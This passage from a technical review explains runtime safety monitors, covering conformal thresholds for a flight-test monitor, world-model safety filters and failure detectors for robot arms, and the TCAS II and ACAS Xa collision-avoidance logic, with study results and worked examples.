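|---|---|
| Learned score | Nearest neighbours of the forecast |
| No forecast | Nearest neighbours of the 18 recorded numbers |
| Compressed data | Nearest neighbours after reducing the 18 numbers to 6 |
| Current acceleration | Present lateral acceleration |
| Forecast acceleration | Predicted lateral acceleration |

The average miss rates stayed below the chosen limits, except with the forecast-acceleration rule, which went slightly over. Feldman, Harp and colleagues attribute the excess to averaging over a limited number of training sets. The learned score raised false alarms on fewer safe flights than every alternative except forecast acceleration.

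Forecast acceleration is a hand-written rule that uses only the part of the forecast that defines danger, the lateral acceleration. The nearest-neighbour score has to learn from examples that lateral acceleration matters more than, say, roll rate, so it unsurprisingly did worse. The forecast was useful, since the same rule did much worse with the current acceleration. Anyone who can write down the limit and predict the relevant quantity probably doesn't need a learned score, and can still use the conformal threshold.

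A learned score is more useful when the definition of danger is too slow to calculate in flight or exists only in someone's judgement. Feldman, Harp and colleagues suggest an example of each: detailed analysis of an aircraft's structural loads, and a pilot's decision to abort. In the earlier study by Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, a person watched 200 simulated flights of a camera-guided quadcopter and stopped the 45 that seemed unlikely to pass through a gate. No simple formula defined those failures, but a nearest-neighbour monitor could learn from the images and keep its average miss rate below the chosen limit.

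### Few misses can mean many false alarms

The conformal guarantee applies even if the score is useless. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* with a monitor that predicts when a robot will fail to pick up an object. With a target miss rate of 5%, the monitor missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful attempts. When they replaced its score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. A random score cannot distinguish failures from successful attempts, so a threshold that catches 95% of failures also flags about 95% of successful attempts.

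The threshold depends only on the unsafe examples' scores. Luo, Zhao and colleagues point out that developers can therefore simulate far more unsafe runs than would occur in reality without weakening the limit on misses.

The flight-test monitor also shows the pilot a conformal p-value, a number between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm when the p-value reaches the chosen miss rate. The p-value measures how dangerous a forecast looks compared with unsafe runs shortly before they reached the limit. For example, a forecast that scores lower than 30 of the 50 unsafe examples looks more dangerous than most of them, and its p-value is 31/51, or 61%. This is not the probability that the flight will become unsafe, which also depends on the base rate, as with EvoEye's scores.

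### One monitor and one aircraft

The limit on misses holds on average over many possible training sets, so a particular monitor may exceed it. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that this variation can be large when there are few calibration examples.

The variation is easiest to calculate when the threshold comes from 50 separate unsafe runs. With a 10% target and k = 46, about 43% of the possible sets of runs would produce a monitor with a true miss rate above 10%, and about 11% would produce one above 15%. Raising k to 49 would reduce the first figure to about 3% but cause more false alarms. The flight-test monitor reuses its examples, so these figures apply to it only roughly. In repeated trials of the same method with 30 unsafe examples, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues found that the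 share of unsafe cases detected varied but generally stayed close to the target.

Averaging the results of ten training sets hides this variation, but a test pilot would fly with only one monitor and in one aircraft, perhaps many times. In the simulation, the aircraft's parameters determine what happens during the manoeuvre, so if the monitor misses the danger once, it will miss it every time the pilot repeats the manoeuvre in that aircraft. A 10% miss rate therefore means that the monitor fails for up to one in ten of the aircraft that would become unsafe, rather than on one in ten flights of each.

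### When the real aircraft differs from the simulated ones

Exchangeability requires the real aircraft to be like another random draw from the simulator. The guarantee may fail if the aircraft's parameters lie outside the simulated range or are unusual within it, or if a linear model cannot describe how the aircraft moves. As with ProbGuard, more simulated runs would not solve this problem.

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues give a limit on the damage. Let d be the total variation distance between simulated and real unsafe cases, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. Then

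miss rate ≤ ε + [N/(N + 1)] × (2d − d²)

With 50 unsafe runs and a 10% target, a distance of only 0.1 raises the limit to about 29%. The researchers also tested such a change with a simulated quadcopter that sometimes hit pillars. When all the training flights started in one half of the room, misses increased as more test flights started in the other half. When a quarter or half of the training flights started in that other half, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target. Rare kinds of failure therefore did little to raise the miss rate as long as the training data contained some examples of them.

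Engineers can choose a more cautious threshold if they know how far the simulator might be from reality. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, developed a method whose guarantee holds up to a stated distance. But they acknowledge that engineers often don't know this distance in advance, so the guarantee depends on an assumption about it. Adaptive conformal methods, which some robots use, instead adjust their limits during operation.

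Calibrating on real-world data avoids the simulation gap. Luo, Zhao and colleagues used recordings of real driving in Boston and Singapore for both calibration and testing, and defined danger as another road user coming too close. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the miss rate stayed within its limit and the false positive rate was well below 1%. Test pilots can hardly collect 50 real violations of a safety limit for each new aircraft, so the flight-test monitor relies on simulation.

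Thresholds calibrated on simulated data can be less reliable on real data. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) used conformal prediction to calculate a set of possible positions and orientations for a spacecraft in an image. With thresholds from synthetic images, the sets should have contained the true position and orientation 90% of the time. On photographs of a physical model, they contained them 80.4% of the time in soft light and 66.0% in harsh, direct light.

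Some of these failures were easy to notice because no position fitted the data. But for 8.0% of the soft-light images and 18.1% of the harsh-light ones, the method returned a set that looked valid but was wrong. Chenni and colleagues largely corrected the problem by using a neural network to make the synthetic images look like the photographs before calibration, which raised the two success rates to about 93%. The correction needed real images but not their true positions. The size of the gap also depended on the target, and the uncorrected thresholds still met a 95% target in both kinds of light.

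The nearest-neighbour method has come closest to a real flight test in 30 flights of a small quadcopter around furniture and other obstacles. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues trained the monitor on simulated flights that a person had labelled, and used it to steer the quadcopter away from danger. The p-value always stayed below the alarm threshold in simulation, and usually did in the real flights. The exceptions may have occurred because the quadcopter did not move exactly as the model predicted. These flights tested whether the quadcopter could avoid danger, so they did not measure how often the monitor would miss it.

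## Robots that judge danger by imagined outcomes: safety filters built on world models

The flight-test monitor's simulator was a set of equations with a known range of parameters. Many dangers for a household robot have no such equations. When a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets, for example, the risk of a spill depends on the bag's stiffness, the grip and how the sweets slide over one another, which engineers would struggle to model by hand. A world model replaces the hand-built simulator with a neural network trained on recorded robot data to predict what follows an action.

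A safety filter built on a world model uses the model to predict the outcome of each proposed action before the robot carries it out, and substitutes a safer action if the prediction leads towards danger. Both the monitor that detects the danger and the fallback that supplies the safer action are learned. The filter's score indicates the danger at one moment and is not a probability or an accident rate.

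### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter of this kind in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. An encoder compresses the camera image and other sensor readings into a shorter list of numbers z, called the latent state. In one test, it reduced an image with 49,152 colour values to 544 numbers. A second network predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a longer imagined sequence of latent states.

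People then label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier ℓ(z) learns to give positive values to safe states and negative values to failures. The classifier recognises a spill only once it is visible, which is too late to prevent it. The filter therefore also needs a value function V(z), which gives the worst classifier value ahead if the robot does its best to stay safe:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

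The maximum is over all the actions the robot could take next. This is a Bellman equation, which defines a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it.

Suppose nothing has spilled yet and ℓ(z) is 0.8. The arm can keep lifting, stop or lower the bag, and these actions lead to states with values of −0.5, −0.2 and −0.1, respectively. Even the highest of these values is negative, so V(z) is −0.1 and a spill is now unavoidable. If lowering the bag led to a state with a value of 0.4, V(z) would be 0.4 and the arm could still prevent the spill.

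Nobody can solve this equation exactly for hundreds of numbers. Nakamura and colleagues approximated it with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, inside the world model. In the simplest test they started each imagined sequence from a recorded observation and stopped it after 25 steps, before the predictions drifted too far from the data. They also used a slightly different equation that reinforcement learning can solve more reliably:

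V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

With γ just below 1, the result is close to the original but gives a little less weight to distant dangers.

While the robot works, the filter predicts the state that would follow the proposed action. If that state's safety value is above a threshold ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest predicted safety value. In theory ε could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on the real robot to allow for errors and delays. The rule resembles the Simplex switch for the balanced pendulum, except that the set of recoverable states comes from a learned model.

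### Toppling blocks and spilling sweets

The first test was a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. This problem has an exact solution, so the researchers could check the value function against it. The value function flagged 98.6% of the unsafe states and 2.7% of the safe ones. From 250 starting points where a crash was avoidable, the fallback avoided it 240 times, while a version that knew the car's exact position avoided it 246 times.

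The second test used a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. In one unsafe run, the value function turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged the failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

The next table gives the results from 50 starting positions. The comparison filter used the same world model but estimated the risk of a future failure instead of the worst state ahead.

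| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Comparison, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Comparison, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter prevented almost half of the failures without stopping the robot from finishing. The comparison filter was very sensitive to its risk limit, and halving that limit made the arm fail to finish most of its attempts.

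For the physical test, a Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 real recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed safe lifts and 150 showed spills. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a poor controller on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4, only one sweet fell out.

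A good controller spilled one sweet in its 15 runs, both with and without the filter, so the filter did not achieve its results by blocking every lift. The filter slowed a human operator who swung the bag from side to side, but did not intervene when the operator lifted the bag by the open end.

### When the model predicts a safe outcome for an unsafe action

The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues think the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the prediction network had not been trained on how they moved. With the Classic bag, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not stop it.

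A world model can predict the wrong outcome whenever an action takes it outside its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car and two danger zones. The training recordings never showed the car entering one of the zones. When the researchers asked the model to predict a drive into that zone, the imagined car jumped to a safe position elsewhere. The value function learns from such predictions, so it can rate a fatal action as safe.

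Checking whether the predicted state is unusual doesn't reveal the error, because the state looks ordinary. The model's training data covered the car's final position but not the action that the model predicted would lead there.

Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the car's training data, the filter classified states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could save the car. This error wastes time, whereas an overoptimistic prediction can cause an accident.

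### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

The filter that Seo and colleagues proposed in May 2025 measures how unfamiliar each step is and treats very unfamiliar steps as failures. For the robot arm, they trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state. The five tend to agree where they have seen plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. The uncertainty score is

u = H(average of the five predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

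Each prediction is a probability distribution, and H is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. If all five networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because every prediction treats the outcome as random. If each network predicts a narrow range in a different place, u is large, because the predictions differ, which reflects a lack of knowledge.

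A conformal threshold ε, calculated from familiar runs that the researchers held back, limits how often the filter wrongly treats familiar steps as unfamiliar. It can't guarantee that the filter recognises every unfamiliar one. The filter then replaces ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the state is a known failure or u exceeds ε. Since the value function looks ahead, the robot also avoids states from which it could only move into the unfamiliar.

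Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that pulled the middle block out of a stack of three. They used two controllers, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating demonstrations.

| Controller | Filter | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 41% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Original | 30% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Uncertainty-aware | 20% | 8% |
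| Imitation | None | 44% | 4% |
| Imitation | Original | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation | Uncertainty-aware | 15% | 28% |

With the imitating controller, the original filter led to more failures than having no filter. The uncertainty-aware filter prevented about two thirds of the failures, but more than a quarter of the attempts ran out of time.

More data can remove the uncertainty-aware filter's advantage. In a version of the car test, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 careful drives with a varying number of random ones, some of which ended in the danger zone. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a filter's accuracy on safe states and on unsafe ones, for which guessing scores 50%. With 50 random drives, the original filter scored 84% and the uncertainty-aware one 93%. With 500, both reached 97%.

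A real robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower. The researchers replayed the commands from 50 attempts that had toppled the tower, with a filter that could override them. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the original filter and in 8% with the uncertainty-aware one.

This is a large gain, but every replay began as a failure, so a filter that froze the arm would have scored 0%. Other evidence is needed to show that the filter allows useful work. A human operator could tilt and extract blocks with the filter on, but Seo and colleagues did not count unnecessary interventions, and they used the same tower arrangement throughout.

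### Responding to observed errors

Five networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) showed this with a simulated car that entered a slippery area and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks still agreed with one another, so the uncertainty score stayed low until the car crashed.

Their own filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. The error is the distance between the predicted latent state ẑ and the state z that the encoder derives from the new image:

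e = ‖z − ẑ‖

The filter uses recent errors to calculate a radius q around the next prediction. It searches within this radius for the state with the lowest safety value and uses that value in the override rule. For example, if the threshold is 0.2 and the predicted state has a value of 0.3, the original filter would allow the action. The adaptive filter would override the action if a state within the radius had a value of 0.1.

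Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radius during operation. The initial radius is meant to cover 80% of errors, so the allowed miss rate α starts at 20%. With the researchers' settings, an error outside the radius lowers α from 20% to 16%, which makes the next radius larger, while an error inside it raises α to 21% instead. Errors from earlier calibration runs set a maximum radius, because a very large one would include states that could never occur.

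In the hardware test, a Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed attempts in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. In familiar conditions, all the filters prevented many of the failures. When the researchers made the arm jerk the tomato out, the original filter prevented few failures, while the uncertainty-aware and adaptive filters continued to work well.

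The third condition delayed the camera images by ten frames, or two thirds of a second. The delayed images still looked familiar, so the uncertainty-aware filter responded too weakly. The best alternative rescued 50% fewer attempts than the adaptive filter.

Replays cannot show whether a robot gets stuck after an intervention, because the recorded commands continue regardless of what the filter does. In a simulated task where the controller could respond to interventions, the uncertainty-aware filter had the fewest failures when conditions changed, but it often stalled the arm. The arm completed the most attempts with the adaptive filter.

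The adaptive filter also has to observe an error before it can become more cautious, so it may react too late if the first bad prediction is about the accident itself. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but well within the arm's 67-millisecond cycle.

### What the compressed state leaves out

Even a perfect prediction of the next latent state is of little use if the encoder has discarded information about the source of danger. World models usually learn to keep whatever helps them predict the next latent state, and this may not include a small obstacle. A safe scene and a dangerous one can then have the same latent state, so the filter can't refuse the dangerous one without also refusing the safe one.

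*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) measures this conservatism by grouping recorded actions into cells, each containing similar actions taken in similar latent states. It then calculates the overlap, which is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

Suppose one cell has 40 safe actions and no unsafe ones, a second has 30 safe and 1 unsafe, and a third has 30 safe and 9 unsafe. The overlap is 60%, because 60 of the 100 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the second and third cells to catch all ten unsafe actions, so it refuses at least 60% of the safe ones. Mootz and colleagues prove that the overlap always equals the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can refuse while catching every unsafe one. A filter that can distinguish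 actions within a cell may refuse fewer safe actions.

One experiment compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block visible only in the camera image. Each filter's threshold was set to miss about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Latent state | Overlap | Missed, all dangers | Missed, block only | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
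| From the planner's world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Same, with safety labels added in training | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| From a separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The planner's latent state left out the block almost entirely. When Mootz and colleagues moved the block so that a dangerous action became safe, the first filter gave the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs. With the separate encoder, trained only to recognise danger, the decisions were correct for both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

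The first filter also met its 2% target for the average miss rate while missing 15.3% of the dangers that the block caused. A limit on the average miss rate can therefore hide a much higher rate for one kind of danger. The other two designs had the same problem to different degrees.

A poor latent state matters more when fewer misses are acceptable. At a 20% miss rate, all three filters refused about 4% of safe actions. At 0.2%, the first refused 67% and the third 28%. The planner reached 72% of its goals both without a filter and with the separate-encoder filter, but 37% of its runs ended against a wall without a filter, compared with 6% with that one. These results come from one maze and one world model, without a physical robot.

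### Detectors that learn only from successful runs

The filters above need, or at least benefit from, recordings of failures. Causing hundreds of failures is acceptable when a robot handles sweets, but not when it operates on patients. A failure detector can instead learn from successful runs alone, as SelfOracle did from normal driving.

FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) presented in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, predicts failures without a world model. For the first of its two scores, a fixed network with random weights converts camera features into numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on successful runs. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar scenes.

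The second score measures the controller's uncertainty. The controller generates many plans for the same scene, and FIPER calculates their entropy. If half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, they vary widely but form two tight groups, so the entropy is low. Plans scattered in all directions have high entropy.

FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short period and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. On average across five tasks, it flagged 91% of failed runs and 35% of successful ones. Raising an alarm when either total exceeded its threshold would have caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

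Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for two kinds of threshold, but these results come from a third kind, which the proof does not cover. With one of the proven kinds, FIPER flagged 16% of successful runs but only 72% of failures. For each method, the researchers also chose the threshold type and time window that worked best across the five test tasks. This makes the comparison fair, but the figures may be too optimistic for a new task.

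The surgical detector in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model that takes four recent images and the next four commands, and learns which images normally follow. The model uses flow matching, which turns random noise into a likely latent state in small steps. During operation, the detector runs these steps backwards from the state that the camera actually shows. An abnormal state usually ends up farther from the centre of the noise distribution than an ordinary one, so the detector uses the squared distance from the centre as its score.

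The threshold for each task is the highest score from 19 successful runs. This applies the flight-test monitor's conformal rule to successes and limits the false alarm rate to 5% on average.

Huang and colleagues tested the detector on 320 failed and 80 successful runs. With the camera on the robot's wrist, it flagged 95.6% of the failures and 2.5% of the successes. When they used the same world model's prediction error as the score, it flagged only 19.7% of the failures, and when they used the model's uncertainty, it flagged 4.1%. Prediction error missed so many failures partly because normal movements vary, so a difference from a single prediction may not mean that anything is wrong. Cao and Bansal's filter avoids part of this problem because a large error widens its search for danger but does not trigger an alarm by itself.

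The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the failures, for example by opening the gripper or adding artificial blood to the image. The detector caught 98.7% of these, but only 87.8% of the 90 that occurred naturally. The natural failures are probably a better guide to ordinary use. Alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, so a fallback would often have to limit the damage instead of preventing the failure.

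### Simulated and real results side by side

The next table compares the two detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged.

| Detector | Simulated tasks | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Sorting blocks 66%, stacking blocks 73%, pushing a T-shaped object 71% | Folding a rope 85%, pushing a chair 96% |
| Surgical, wrist camera | Picking up a needle 99%, placing a ring 92% | Pulling back tissue 99%, inserting a tube 96% |
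| Surgical, fixed camera | Picking up a needle 72%, placing a ring 64% | Pulling back tissue 100%, inserting a tube 79% |

Both detectors did at least as well on real robots as in simulation, but neither study ran the same task in both settings, so the differences reflect the tasks and failures as well as the gap between simulation and reality. The researchers also set the thresholds for the real tasks using real runs, so the results don't show whether a threshold from a simulator would work on a physical robot.

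They do measure real alarm and miss rates, which is the second of the three levels of agreement. For the surgical detector, a threshold set from 19 successful real runs produced no false alarms in 40 later ones. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The real tasks used synthetic tissue, and a single operator supplied all the demonstrations, so the rates might change in an operating theatre.

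The hardware tests of the filters mainly support the claim that the world model's ranking of actions by danger agrees with real outcomes. On the Skittles task, the actions that the world model rated as dangerous would generally have caused a spill, and it gave higher values to safe lifts. The monitor's miss rate can't be calculated from the remaining spills, because a spill can also happen when the monitor raises an alarm in time but the fallback fails, as with the Classic M&M's.

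None of the hardware tests checks absolute probabilities. A value of 0.3 from a latent filter is a safety margin and doesn't give a chance of failure. As with EvoEye, precision depends on how often runs fail. About 99% of the wrist camera's alarms were correct when 80% of the runs were failures. If only 1% of runs failed, about 28% of alarms would be correct at the same false-alarm and miss rates.

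## Aircraft collision avoidance: from the rules of TCAS II to the optimised logic of ACAS Xa

For decades, airliners have carried a runtime safety monitor called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and tells them how to climb, descend or level off. Its intended successor, ACAS Xa, gives largely the same instructions but takes them from a table computed in advance from a probabilistic risk model. In both systems the fallback is usually a manoeuvre by the crew, who may respond late or not at all, so any estimate of the benefit depends on assumptions about how pilots respond.

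A traffic advisory alerts the crew to a nearby aircraft, and a resolution advisory specifies the vertical manoeuvre they should make. Resolution advisories are rare. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) cites an estimate of one per 7,259 flight hours in core European airspace.

### How TCAS II chooses an advisory

TCAS II sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, altitude and approximate direction. It then estimates the time to the closest point of approach, which is similar to the time to collision used for road vehicles. For example, two aircraft 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots are about 30 seconds from that point.

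The system compares this time with a limit that rises from 15 seconds at low altitudes to 35 seconds at high ones. It also has limits for the predicted horizontal and vertical distances at the closest point, so it does not raise an alarm about an aircraft that will pass far above or below.

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) gives an example of two aircraft in level flight approaching head-on at about 8,000 feet. TCAS issues its advisory about 26 seconds before they pass. If their altitudes differ by 350 to 600 feet, it tells the crew to stay level or limit their vertical speed. If the difference is smaller, it tells them to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, and later at 2,500 if the aircraft are still too close vertically. When both aircraft carry the system, the units coordinate by radio so that they do not send both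 crews in the same direction.

The standard takes 744 pages to define the complete rules, according to Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*. The rules are also hard to change. Holland and colleagues report that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes.

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) explain in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* that the version before 7.1 sometimes failed to reverse an advisory, for example from climb to descend, when the situation got worse. European researchers discovered this fault through modelling in early 2000, and monitoring later detected it in real flights. The fault probably contributed to a near collision over Japan in 2001 and to the collision over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, which killed everyone on both aircraft.

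The other fault appeared only in service. Pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" were supposed to climb or descend more slowly, but recordings showed that an unexpectedly high number did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". A simulation in which pilots always follow the advisory correctly could not have revealed this confusion.

### How ACAS Xa's table is calculated

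ACAS Xa replaces most of the hand-written rules for choosing an advisory with the solution to a Markov decision process. This extends a Markov chain like ProbGuard's with a choice of action in each state and a cost for each outcome.

The states describe the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds and the time left before they meet. The actions are the possible advisories, or no advisory. The probabilities describe how the aircraft might move and how the pilots might respond. There is a penalty for a near collision and for every new, strengthened or reversed advisory.

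Let J(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards. Then

J(s) = min [c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

The minimum is over all actions a, c is the immediate cost, and p is the probability that the next state will be s′. Dynamic programming solves this equation by starting at the closest point of approach, where the outcome is known, and working back one step at a time.

In this example with invented numbers, a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10. Another aircraft is climbing towards yours, and there is a 10% chance that it will still be climbing in ten seconds. If it is, an alert at that point would leave a 3% chance of a near collision, for an expected penalty of 10 + 30 = 40. Doing nothing would leave a 50% chance, for an expected penalty of 500. The best choice at that point is therefore to alert.

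The calculation then moves back to the present. The other aircraft has a 10% chance of continuing to climb, and no alert is needed if it levels off, so waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 40 = 4. If an immediate alert would leave a 0.1% chance of a near collision, its expected cost is 10 + 1 = 11, so the table entry is to wait. If the chance of a continued climb were 50%, the expected cost of waiting would be 20 and the entry would be to alert now.

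The costs also affect when ACAS Xa issues an alert. If an alert cost 30 instead of 10, waiting would again be slightly better in the second case, at 30 compared with 31. Engineers can therefore make ACAS Xa more or less cautious by changing the costs, without writing a new rule.

Every second in flight, ACAS Xa estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft as a set of weighted possibilities and uses the precomputed table to find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. It also applies extra rules, for example to avoid advising a descent near the ground.

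ACAS Xa's developers used dynamic programming to optimise its logic against an explicit model of aircraft and pilots, whereas EvoEye is a neural network trained on crashes. Stroeve points out that dynamic programming belongs to the same family of methods as reinforcement learning, but ACAS Xa's logic table does not change during flight.

Dynamic programming finds the best strategy if the model is perfect and has a finite number of states. Real aircraft move continuously and pilots are hard to predict, so the table is optimal only for the simplified model and the chosen costs. Outsiders cannot fully check that model or those costs from the published standard. According to Stroeve's paper on agent-based modelling, it defines 362 algorithms but leaves out the decision process and the costs behind the table.

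### Choosing the costs

Nobody knew in advance which costs would produce sensible advice. Holland and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory went through nine versions in fifteen months. They compared each with TCAS in simulation and then adjusted the costs.

The first version of ACAS X reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. They also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one, which led to more advisories to level off and fewer to climb or descend. By the ninth version, ACAS X reversed its advisories about two thirds less often than TCAS.

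People therefore still decided what counted as good advice, but by judging simulated results and changing costs, so any error in the simulation could affect the finished table.

### What the risk ratio measures

Collisions between airliners are too rare to use for comparing two versions of a system. Researchers instead simulate near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The main measure is the risk ratio:

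risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

A ratio of 5% means that the system reduces near collisions by 95%, counting any that it causes. The ratio measures the system's benefit, not the risk at a given moment or the accident rate.

The simulated encounters come from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft come close to one another. Espindle and colleagues used one based on nine months of American radar data, which covered 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. They drew 500,000 artificial encounters from it, oversampling the informative ones and using weights to correct for this. They then simulated each encounter with different equipment and pilot responses.

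The table shows their results for version 7.1 beside earlier ones from a European encounter model. The European results cover the improved reversals but not the new "Level off" advisory.

| Situation | Risk ratio, American model | Risk ratio, European model |
|---|---|---|
| Both crews respond | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| One of the two crews does not respond | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.29% | 22.1% |

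If one crew ignores its advisory, the risk in the American model is six times as high. Part of the increase comes from near collisions that TCAS itself causes, for example by directing one aircraft into the path of another whose crew has not responded. These add 0.31 percentage points to the risk ratio when both crews respond and 4.27 when one does not.

The European risk ratios are higher partly because more aircraft in the European encounter model are climbing or descending, which makes their future altitude harder to predict. Between 60% and 75% of aircraft in the American encounters fly level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European ones. A risk ratio therefore depends on the mix of encounters as well as on the system.

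The risk ratio does not depend on how often encounters happen, because that rate cancels out. To get an absolute risk, Espindle and colleagues multiplied the probability of a near collision per encounter by the observed rate of 0.0163 encounters per flight hour. Their figures imply one near collision per 20,000 flight hours without TCAS and one per 1.2 million with it, if both crews always respond.

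Espindle and colleagues checked the simulation against some real data. Among aircraft that had received real advisories below 18,000 feet, 60% to 70% were flying level, which is close to the model's figure. But when the researchers tried to recreate encounters recorded near Boston, the simulation matched only about a quarter of the observed sequences of advisories and surrounding traffic. A model can therefore describe typical traffic well even if it often fails to reproduce individual encounters.

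### How much safer is ACAS Xa?

In 2013, Holland and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. They also replayed more than 100,000 encounters that had triggered TCAS in busy American airspace. They report in their summary that ACAS X issued 59% fewer alerts, but in one passage they give the reduction as 50%.

Many of the alerts ACAS X avoided were unnecessary. About half of the recorded TCAS alerts came from aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically, which is a normal procedure in the United States when pilots can see each other. ACAS X reduced alerts in these encounters by 67%.

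The 3.60% risk ratio for TCAS is more than twice the 1.59% that Espindle and colleagues found when both crews responded. Comparing their figure with the 2013 figure for ACAS X would suggest an improvement of only 7%. Risk ratios are therefore useful mainly for comparing systems within one study, where the encounters and assumptions are the same.

Later European estimates of the benefit were smaller. *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), gives risk ratios of 4.9% for TCAS II and 4% for ACAS Xa, a reduction of 18%. These figures cover only the logic that chooses the advisories, not factors such as the performance of the surveillance equipment.

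Stroeve also summarises a 2022 validation study by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. In the study, ACAS Xa reduced risk by 16% to 24% when the pilots followed their advisories and by 47% when one did not, and it reduced the number of advisories by about 60%. These results are therefore closer to the earlier estimate of the reduction in alerts than to the earlier estimate of a 59% reduction in risk, although the studies used different traffic and different versions of ACAS X.

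### When a small sensor error changes the advice

Validation studies have usually simulated each encounter once, with exact altitudes, and allowed for altimeter errors afterwards. At 12,000 feet, the error of one altimeter has a standard deviation of about 54 feet, so the error in the altitude difference between two aircraft has a standard deviation of about √2 × 54 = 76 feet. If the simulated aircraft pass 200 feet apart vertically, this method gives a chance of about 10% that their true vertical separation was less than 100 feet.

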